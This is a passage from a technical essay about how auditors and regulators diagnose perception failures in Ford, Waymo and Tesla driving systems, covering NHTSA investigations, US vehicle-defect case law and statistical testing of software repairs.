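Emergency braking in the Mach-E requires the highest confidence level, 5 out of 5, from the camera and radar together. In the Philadelphia crash, the level was 0. The camera system had not detected a threat, although its checks showed no blockage or fault. The NTSB therefore thinks the late detection came from the radar alone, which may not have been enough to trigger emergency braking. The forward collision warning requires less certainty, and the system requested one in the last 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help.

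Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current camera and radar systems to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed. If so, the failure was a known limit of the design. Standard tests did not reveal this limit to buyers, because when Ford built these cars, US tests of emergency braking with a stopped vehicle went up to only 25 mph, and European ones up to about 50 mph.

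Much less is known about the San Antonio crash, because the car's BlueCruise module recorded nothing about it. Ford suggested that the module had lost power. Data from another module show that emergency braking was switched on and that the car did not request it. The NTSB infers from this that the system did not detect a hazard. That inference seems too strong, because in Philadelphia the system detected the stopped car and still did not request braking. The same could have happened in San Antonio, where the road was straight and lit and the Honda had been in plain view for about 12 seconds.

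From September 2029, a federal standard will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the standard doesn't specify how much it must slow the car. Even late braking can make a crash much less dangerous. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking 146 feet (45 metres) before a stopped vehicle would hit it at about 39 mph. In one study the board cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury was about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower one.

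### The drivers and the probable causes

The driver in San Antonio was using the car's central screen to follow directions to a charging station. The driver-monitoring system issued alerts 29 and 8 seconds before impact. In the last five seconds, the driver's short glances at the road totaled about a second at most. Each glance reset the system's timer, so the system classed the driver as attentive.

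In Philadelphia, the driver was traveling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and blood tests also found cannabis. An image from the driver-facing camera shows what looks like a phone held near the top of the steering wheel. The monitoring system recorded with high confidence that the driver was paying attention to the road for five seconds.

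That system is also a perception model, and the NTSB investigated its error as an auditor should. Investigators seated someone in the same position in another Mach-E and asked them to look at a phone held above the steering wheel. The system consistently classified the person's gaze as directed at the windshield. Its camera points up at the driver's face from the steering column and can't capture an object between the wheel and the windshield. The investigators established the cause with this simple intervention, without examining the network.

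In March 2026 the NTSB determined that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed this failure to distraction, probably by the navigation system, and to overreliance on the automation. It also cited two contributing causes, the inability of Ford's system, including emergency braking, to detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda's position in the lane, which may have resulted from its driver being drunk. In Philadelphia, the board attributed the driver's failure to the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, to distraction, probably by a phone, and to overreliance on and misuse of the automation. It cited the driver's speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limiting feature properly with BlueCruise as contributing causes.

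The board lists a failure to detect the stopped vehicle as a contributing cause only for San Antonio, where there is no detection data. Oddly, it doesn't list one for Philadelphia, despite having detection data for that crash. The board may have considered speed the more basic problem in Philadelphia, since it found that warnings and emergency braking would have been more likely to help at 45 mph. Still, anyone who used the probable causes to count perception failures would include the less certain case and leave out the better documented one.

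### Where the Ford investigation stands

EA25001 covers about 129,000 Mach-Es. For the upgrade, NHTSA reviewed 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of other incidents involving Ford's driver assistance, including models without BlueCruise. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle or another stationary object in its lane. Many owners complained that cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle, so either they had to brake hard or the car's emergency system activated.

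These complaints help show which stage failed. If emergency braking activated, the sensors had detected the vehicle by then. That is consistent with the cruise control ignoring the vehicle, but also with the sensors detecting it late. The rule covers only stationary vehicles, so it can't explain the complaints about slow ones. NHTSA would need a separate explanation for those, and could start by sorting the reports by speed and by whether the other vehicle was moving.

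Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford told regulators its safeguards worked as designed and that inattention or misuse caused most of the incidents. Even if both claims are true, they don't settle whether the design is defective, since the rule also worked as designed. In The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*, Ford says BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention. That condition matters a great deal because Ford's own research in 2018 and 2019 found that some drivers stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings, though Ford says it improved the displays and alerts before the launch.

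The investigation was still open when the Journal's article appeared in early 2026, and there has been no public sign of a closure or recall since. In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford about restrictions on braking, which suggests that the agency is examining those restrictions as well as the sensors.

### Waymo's pole and gates

A driverless car has no driver to avoid the objects it misses. Waymo's cars also have lidar, which measures the shape of a stationary object directly, but they have still hit stationary objects. In a 2024 letter to Waymo, *Information Request ID PE24016-2*, NHTSA noted that several of these were "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid". The cars may have detected these objects and still hit them.

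For the utility pole, this assumption is wrong. On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision could happen only if four conditions were all met:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map had no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
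- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer clear.

The car had therefore detected the pole but given it too low a damage score. Waymo does not define this score, but it is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. Without such an estimate, a driverless car would brake for harmless objects such as plastic bags. An auditor who looked only for missed detections would not have found this perception error.

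Looking inside the network could help here if the score came from a learned model. An attribution map or feature analysis might suggest whether the pole's thinness, wooden surface or position in the alley had lowered the score, and editing the sensor data could then test each possibility. If the score came from a written table of object types, the auditor would need only the table and the type the system assigned to the pole. The recall report does not establish where the score came from, and Waymo entered "NR", for "not reported", in the field for the cause.

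The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) asks how poles with low damage scores could have passed Waymo's reviews, simulations and road tests. The four conditions partly explain this, since the car would probably have driven down the middle of the same alley without trouble. But they don't explain why nobody had directly checked the scores of such common objects, a check that would not have required a rare combination of circumstances.

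Waymo changed both the software and the map in all 672 vehicles. This was the safer course, but if there are no more pole crashes, Waymo can't tell from that alone which change was responsible. It could find out by rerunning the approach to the Phoenix pole in simulation with each change alone.

The evidence about gates and chains is much less clear. In its information requests, NHTSA cited seven collisions with them between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None caused an injury. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covers 1,212 vehicles, attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response after detection.

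Read literally, this wording implies that the cars detected the barriers in some way, but they may have detected a chain too late, in the wrong place or as something harmless. The word "or" also leaves open whether the fault lay in perception or in the response, and the 16 collisions may not all have had the same cause. A chain across a driveway reflects few lidar pulses, so a very late detection is plausible. A closed gate is much larger, so a failure to respond seems more likely there. Both explanations are guesses, and Waymo again did not report the cause.

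NHTSA probably knows more, since it asked Waymo in its letter for the causes of each incident, the failure mechanisms, and the company's approach to detecting gated properties. The agency closed the investigation in July 2025, citing the two recalls and its own analysis of the data, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025). The public has only Waymo's statement that the new software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, without a figure. The last listed collision happened on December 11, 2024, while Waymo was still installing that software. It would be useful to know whether that car already had the update.

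Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) uses similar wording, attributing the construction-zone problem to prioritising other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The recall report on flooded lanes was more definite.

### An overturned lorry

In daylight on June 1, 2020, a Tesla Model 3 drove into the roof of a lorry lying on its side across a freeway in Taiwan. The driver reportedly told police that Autopilot was on. The leading explanation is that the detector had rarely, if ever, encountered a vehicle in that position. From an approaching car, the roof would have looked like a large pale rectangle, without the wheels and rear lights that normally mark the back of a lorry.

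The evidence for this explanation is weak. It consists of the lorry's appearance and the tendency of networks to do worse on things that were rare in training, and includes no published record of what the car detected. A rule like Ford's, or a radar return that the software filtered out as a bridge, would have led to the same crash.

An auditor could distinguish between these explanations by placing a stationary lorry on a test track, first upright and then on its side. If the car brakes for the upright lorry but not the overturned one, a rule against responding to stationary objects can't be the whole cause. Rotating a photograph of an upright lorry would be cheaper but less convincing, because a rotated photograph of the rear still doesn't show the roof. Images rendered from a 3D model would be better.

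The detector's internals would be more informative here than in the other cases. If a candidate box fits the lorry well but has a low score for every class, and features that normally respond to vehicles are inactive, the network probably did not recognise it. The auditor would still have to explain why nothing else stopped the car, because some systems also track which parts of the road are occupied and can brake for an obstacle without identifying it.

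| Case | Stage that failed | Evidence that showed it | What an internal explanation would have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford cruise control, both crashes | A rule after detection; in Philadelphia, late detection or selection as well | Ford's description of the design; the Philadelphia module's data | Nothing about the rule; possibly the reason for the late detection |
| Ford emergency braking, Philadelphia | Detection, probably by the camera | First report of the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with confidence 0 | Why the camera network did not respond sooner, if the original frames had survived |
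| Ford emergency braking, San Antonio | Unknown | No braking request; no detection data | Whether the system had detected the Honda at all, but the data needed are missing |
| Waymo, utility pole | Weighing of a detected object, together with a gap in the map | Waymo's recall report | Why the pole's damage score was low |
| Waymo, gates and chains | Detection or response | Waymo's recall report, which leaves both open | Which of the two failed in each collision |
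| Tesla, overturned lorry | Possibly recognition by the detector | The lorry's unusual appearance only | Whether the network responded to it as a vehicle |

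## Turning a diagnosis into a regulatory finding and checking the repair

NHTSA wants to know why Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the update, but it can find a defect without knowing the cause. Under US law, it has to show only that the vehicles have a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

### What counts as a defect

Section 30102 of title 49 of the US Code defines "defect" to include any defect in performance, construction, a component or material. This is nearly circular, so the courts had to supply the meaning, mostly in cases against General Motors. The leading case, *U.S. v. General Motors Corp* (1975), concerned truck wheels that broke. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that vehicles have a defect if they are subject to a significant number of failures in normal operation, including failures from misuse that the manufacturer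 could reasonably have foreseen. The government doesn't have to identify the engineering fault behind the failures.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987) that a "significant" number of failures only has to be more than trivial and need not be a substantial percentage of the vehicles. In principle, NHTSA could therefore count the cars that drove into stopped vehicles without examining the network. A manufacturer also can't defend itself simply by showing that the driver was looking at a phone if it should have expected drivers to do that.

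A defect is harder to prove when no part has broken. In the 1980s, the US government claimed that the rear brakes of GM's X-cars locked too early and made the cars skid. It lost at trial and on appeal. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted earlier cases involving broken parts with one that relied on "circumstantial evidence of performance failure". The road, the tyres or the driver can also cause a skid.

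Failures of driving software are much more like skids than broken wheels. When a car hits a stopped vehicle in fog, no part is broken, and people driving without assistance have the same kind of crash, so NHTSA needs evidence that ties the crash to the software. A log in which the tracker drops the vehicle ahead four seconds before impact would help a great deal, even if nobody knew why the network had lost it. The model's internal mechanism isn't part of the legal test, but whether the agency can meet that test may depend on evidence from the car.

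A regulator that knows the mechanism may also not need to count failures. In its enforcement guidance on automated safety technologies, NHTSA says of software that once the root cause of a hazard is known, a defect exists whether or not any vehicle has failed (NHTSA, 2016, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News, 2016). If an auditor proved that a detector misses cars with flashing hazard lights at night, NHTSA would not have to wait for crashes. This is the agency's own reading of the law, though, and a court might not accept it.

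Proposing a mechanism for a failure does not establish that it caused the failure. On December 4, 2026, NHTSA denied a petition to recall about 2.2 million Teslas for sudden unintended acceleration. The petitioner had suggested that high current demands on the cars' 12-volt systems could cause it. According to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*, the agency found no basis for connecting this hypothesis with the reported incidents, and thought driver error, such as pressing the wrong pedal, was the likely cause. An attribution map would be similarly unpersuasive if nobody had followed it up with an intervention.

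NHTSA must also show that the risk is unreasonable. The D.C. Circuit considered this issue in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, a 1977 case about steering parts that broke. GM had won at trial, but the majority held that the government should have won without a trial. Another judge agreed that GM's win should be overturned but wanted a retrial.

Many failures don't necessarily mean an unreasonable risk. In April 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone app. The agency had reports of about 100 crashes, but they were mostly at low speed and caused minor damage and no injuries, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

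### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in reduced visibility covers far fewer crashes, but their consequences were much worse. FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, in October 2024 after four crashes. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. By the time the agency closed the evaluation in March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The closing notice, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes a common pattern in which FSD did not detect ordinary conditions such as glare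 or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash.

Tesla's answers also revealed other crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The notice doesn't give the number of these crashes, but they may be the two in its table of nine that were reported by the manufacturer. Failure to track or detect a vehicle ahead can't describe all nine, since one victim was a pedestrian.

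NHTSA defines the alleged defect only as failing to warn the driver, not as losing track of the vehicle ahead. A repair could therefore remove the alleged defect by producing earlier warnings, even if FSD still lost track of vehicles in glare. That may be enough for a Level 2 system, but only if the warning leaves the driver time to act.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, on March 18, 2026. It now covers about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. In the opening notice, the agency extends its concern to the updated degradation detector and adds six more recent incidents for analysis. It also suspects that Tesla under-reported crashes for part of the period, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented the company from identifying them uniformly.

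Tesla began working on the update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the pedestrian's death to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla's analysis was that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. Even if Tesla is right about all three, the update would have made no difference to the other six. "Affected" is also vague, because an alert half a second earlier could have affected a crash without preventing it.

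### What NHTSA asked Tesla

In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). These requests go well beyond the agency's letter to Ford a year earlier, which did not mention confidence scores or ask for training data by name.

Request 15 covers two components called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, apparently the older and newer degradation detectors. For each, NHTSA asks for the size of the training, validation and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the classification threshold, and the number of correct and incorrect results. It also asks for ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers the failsafe. The answers could show, for instance, that Tesla trained the older detector on thousands of foggy scenes but very few dusty ones.

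In Request 9, NHTSA asks whether each car in a crash had the Vision Failsafe Ranker or another update, "Direct Photon Count", which Tesla has said eliminates degradation from glare. For each crash, Tesla must assess whether photon counting would have improved object detection and the car's response, or explain why it can't. Oddly, NHTSA doesn't ask for the same assessment of the Ranker, though that is probably the update behind the figure of three in nine. NHTSA should still receive that analysis, because Request 10 covers all tests and simulations related to the alleged defect, and Request 11 requires Tesla to explain how each update relates to the crashes. Tesla must also give the expected and actual reduction in crash rate and state whether it intends to file a recall for the update and, if not, why.

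Several requests concern trade-offs. Request 16 covers every change since April 2023 meant to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, including any effect on missed detections. In Request 14, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. Tesla must also provide everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The document isn't public, so its title is weak evidence of what Tesla knew about the limits of cameras.

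The letter also asks whether each of 15 public statements about FSD is accurate, including Elon Musk's post that it "can operate in all conditions". These statements matter for the legal standard because a company that tells drivers its system can operate in all conditions can reasonably foresee that some will rely on it in fog.

NHTSA still doesn't ask for the network's weights or require Tesla to rerun the software on the crash footage. For individual crashes, it mostly requests playback, such as annotated video and renderings of the planned path. Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after an October crash, lists no outcome for EA26002, and there has been no public sign of a defect finding or recall since.

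### Replaying the nine crashes

An outside auditor with the recordings and both versions of the software could test Tesla's claim. They would first run each crash recording through the version that was in the car, to confirm that the replay reproduces the alerts the car gave. They would then run the same recording through the updated version and note when it first detects poor visibility and when it alerts the driver.

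Replay suits this question unusually well because an alert alone doesn't change the car's motion. So the recording stays valid until the driver would have reacted or the software would have slowed the car.

The timing determines what counts as "affected". A driver travelling at 65 mph needs about 90 metres to stop on a dry road, and a car covers that distance in just over three seconds at that speed.

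| Result for one crash | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| The update alerts the driver more than three seconds before impact | An attentive driver could probably have stopped |
| It alerts the driver earlier than the old version, but later than that | It might have reduced the impact speed |
| It alerts the driver no earlier than the old version | It would not have helped |
| The old version gives an alert that the car never gave | The replay is unreliable for this crash |

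It may be impossible to test the photon counting update by replaying recorded data. Judging by its name, the update works on the raw signal from the camera sensor, before the car turns it into an ordinary image. If the cars stored only compressed video, the information the update needs is gone. This may be why NHTSA allowed Tesla to explain that an assessment isn't possible.

The nine crashes are also an easy test, because Tesla made updates in response to crashes it knew about. An update can handle those scenes well and still fail in similar ones. The six later incidents would be a fairer test. If any of those cars already had the update, what happened on the road is better evidence than a replay. Nine crashes are also so few that, even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, three successes would be compatible with an update that affects anywhere from about 7% to 70% of them.

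### Why the cause still matters

NHTSA can find a defect without knowing its cause, but it would have trouble deciding what to do next. Suppose FSD lost a car ahead in low sun. Three diagnoses would have quite different consequences:

| Diagnosis | Vehicles affected | Other scenes that should fail | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor is overwhelmed, so the image contains no trace of the car | Those with that camera hardware | Oncoming headlights, tunnel exits | Different exposure control or a different sensor |
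| The car is visible in the image, but the network rarely saw glare in training | Those with that version of the network | Glare from any source, but not necessarily fog | Retraining on scenes with glare |
| The network responds to the car, but its score falls below the threshold | Those with that threshold | Anything that lowers scores, including fog and dusk | A lower threshold or a better network |

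The second column determines the size of the recall. Waymo traced the behaviour behind its school-bus recall to its new prediction method, so it could limit the recall to software released from August 20, 2025 until just before November 5. Without that diagnosis, it would have had to guess when the problem began.

The third column lets an auditor test the diagnosis. If overexposure is the cause, the car should also miss vehicles against bright headlights. If it doesn't, the diagnosis is wrong or incomplete, and a repair based on it may work only in the scenes the engineers studied.

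### The recall of Autopilot

NHTSA is still examining whether the software repair from Tesla's December 2023 Autopilot recall worked. The agency's investigation of Autopilot crashes, in which it found at least 13 fatal crashes where foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role, led to the recall of 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla stated that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, although according to Digital Trends it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis.

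NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ24009, in April 2024. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives several reasons. Twenty crashes had occurred after the update, and preliminary NHTSA tests of updated cars had raised concerns. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why they weren't part of the recall.

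As with Waymo's school bus incidents, a count of incidents after the update is of little use without a rate, which here is crashes per mile with Autopilot on. The opt-in problem is more informative, because a car can be counted as repaired while part of the remedy is switched off. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records 2,007,492 vehicles, or 98.8%, as remedied by January 2026. Digital Trends points out that this figure shows that Tesla delivered the fix but doesn't show whether the fix worked.

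Replaying recorded camera data would be of little use here, because the remedy was meant to change how drivers behave. The recordings can't show whether a driver who gets a more prominent alert looks up from a phone. Testing that requires trials with drivers, or data on how they responded before and after the update.

More than two and a half years later, NHTSA has announced no result. Digital Trends connects the recall with a crash on October 13, 2026, in which a Tesla drove into a closed section of a California freeway and seriously injured two police officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators hadn't confirmed that FSD was active. FSD and Autopilot are also different products, so the crash provides little evidence about the Autopilot remedy.

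### Checking a software repair

Sometimes field data are enough. In June 2026, NHTSA closed a case about loss of power steering in Teslas after finding that complaints had fallen following a software release, as The EV Report describes. Drivers notice when the steering becomes heavy, and many of them complain. Few notice that a detector lost a car for two seconds in fog, unless they crash. For rare perception failures, an auditor has to test the repair directly:

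1. **Fix the version.** Record a fingerprint of the old and new software, and ask for a list of everything else that changed. Waymo's school-bus fix came in a release with other improvements around school buses, so even a spotless record afterwards would not have confirmed its diagnosis. A build that contains only the repair avoids this problem.
2. **Repeat the failing scenes.** The old version has to fail in them and the new one has to pass. If the old version also passes, the test doesn't reproduce the problem.
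3. **Vary the scenes along the diagnosed cause.** For glare, this means changing the sun's height, its brightness and the distance to the car ahead, while keeping the rest of the scene the same. The auditor should choose these scenes and withhold them from the manufacturer until the new version is final.
4. **Test for new false alarms.** Run both versions on a large sample of ordinary driving and compare how often each one warns or brakes without a reason.

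A run of successes in step 3 is weaker evidence than it seems. If the failure rate is p, the chance of 60 independent passes is (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

A system that fails in 4.9% of such scenes would therefore pass all 60 tests one time in 20. After 60 passes, the auditor can rule out a failure rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 3%. Ruling out 1% takes 299 passes with no failures, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. If the system fails one of the 60 tests, the auditor can rule out only rates above 7.7%.

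The tests also have to be independent. Sixty versions of one crash scene, each with slightly more haze, are closer to one test than to 60. If the 60 scenes come from only ten places, and the system gives the same result, pass or fail, in every scene from a given place, the auditor in effect has ten tests and can rule out only failure rates above 26%.

Running the old version on the same scenes also helps auditors judge whether the repair explains a clean result. If the old version failed in only 2% of them, an unrepaired system would have a 30% chance of passing all 60, so a clean result would be poor evidence that the repair did anything.

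False alarms need a much larger sample because poor visibility is rare. Suppose the cameras are badly degraded in one minute out of every 1,000, and the repair makes the degradation detector more sensitive:

| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded minutes with an alert | 60% | 85% |
| Clear minutes with an alert | 0.2% | 4% |
| Correct alerts per million minutes | 600 | 850 |
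| False alerts per million minutes | About 2,000 | About 40,000 |

The new version detects many more of the dangerous minutes, but only 2% of its alerts are correct, down from 23%. Drivers would soon learn to ignore the alerts. A manufacturer might then make them less noticeable, which would undo much of the repair.

The model's scores before the threshold is applied can show how the manufacturer achieved the improvement. If both versions give every scene the same score, only the threshold has changed, and that change explains both the improvement and the extra false alarms. If the new version gives foggy scenes higher scores and clear scenes the same scores as before, it has become better at distinguishing foggy scenes from clear ones.

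### What an audit report should state

A regulator, manufacturer or court may rely on an audit report years later, after the software has changed. The report therefore needs enough detail for someone else to judge each explanation and, if they have the access, repeat the analysis behind it. The example entries are for an imaginary audit of a car that lost track of another vehicle in glare.

| What to state | Example |
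|---|---|
| The claim and the stage it concerns | In low sun, the detector scored the car ahead below its threshold of 0.4 |
| The evidence that it is a cause | Editing out the glare raised the score above 0.4 in 34 of 40 frames |
| The software, and who ran it | Version number and fingerprint; the manufacturer ran the auditor's code |
| The source of the images | Original camera data for six crashes, compressed video for three |
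| How well the rerun matched the car's log | The same tracks in all six; no logged scores to compare |
| Every method and setting tried | Three kinds of attribution map, one of which highlighted the road instead |
| The checks on the explanation method | Found a planted glare fault in 41 of 50 images, and wrongly reported one in 4 of 50 |
| Rival causes that remain | The camera may have been slow to adjust its exposure |
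| The vehicles and scenes covered | One hardware version, daylight only, no fog |
| Evidence the auditor could not obtain | Training data; the weights |

The claim should match the evidence. An auditor who has only an attribution map can report that the map was brightest around the sun, but not that glare caused the failure.

The report should also keep the record of failures separate from the explanation for them. Suppose NHTSA shows that a car drove into stopped vehicles in 14 of 20 track runs facing a low sun, and an expert attributes this to a learned feature for bright lights. If a court later rejects the expert's analysis, the 14 failures are still evidence of a defect, but the agency would have to reconsider which vehicles to recall and how to repair them.
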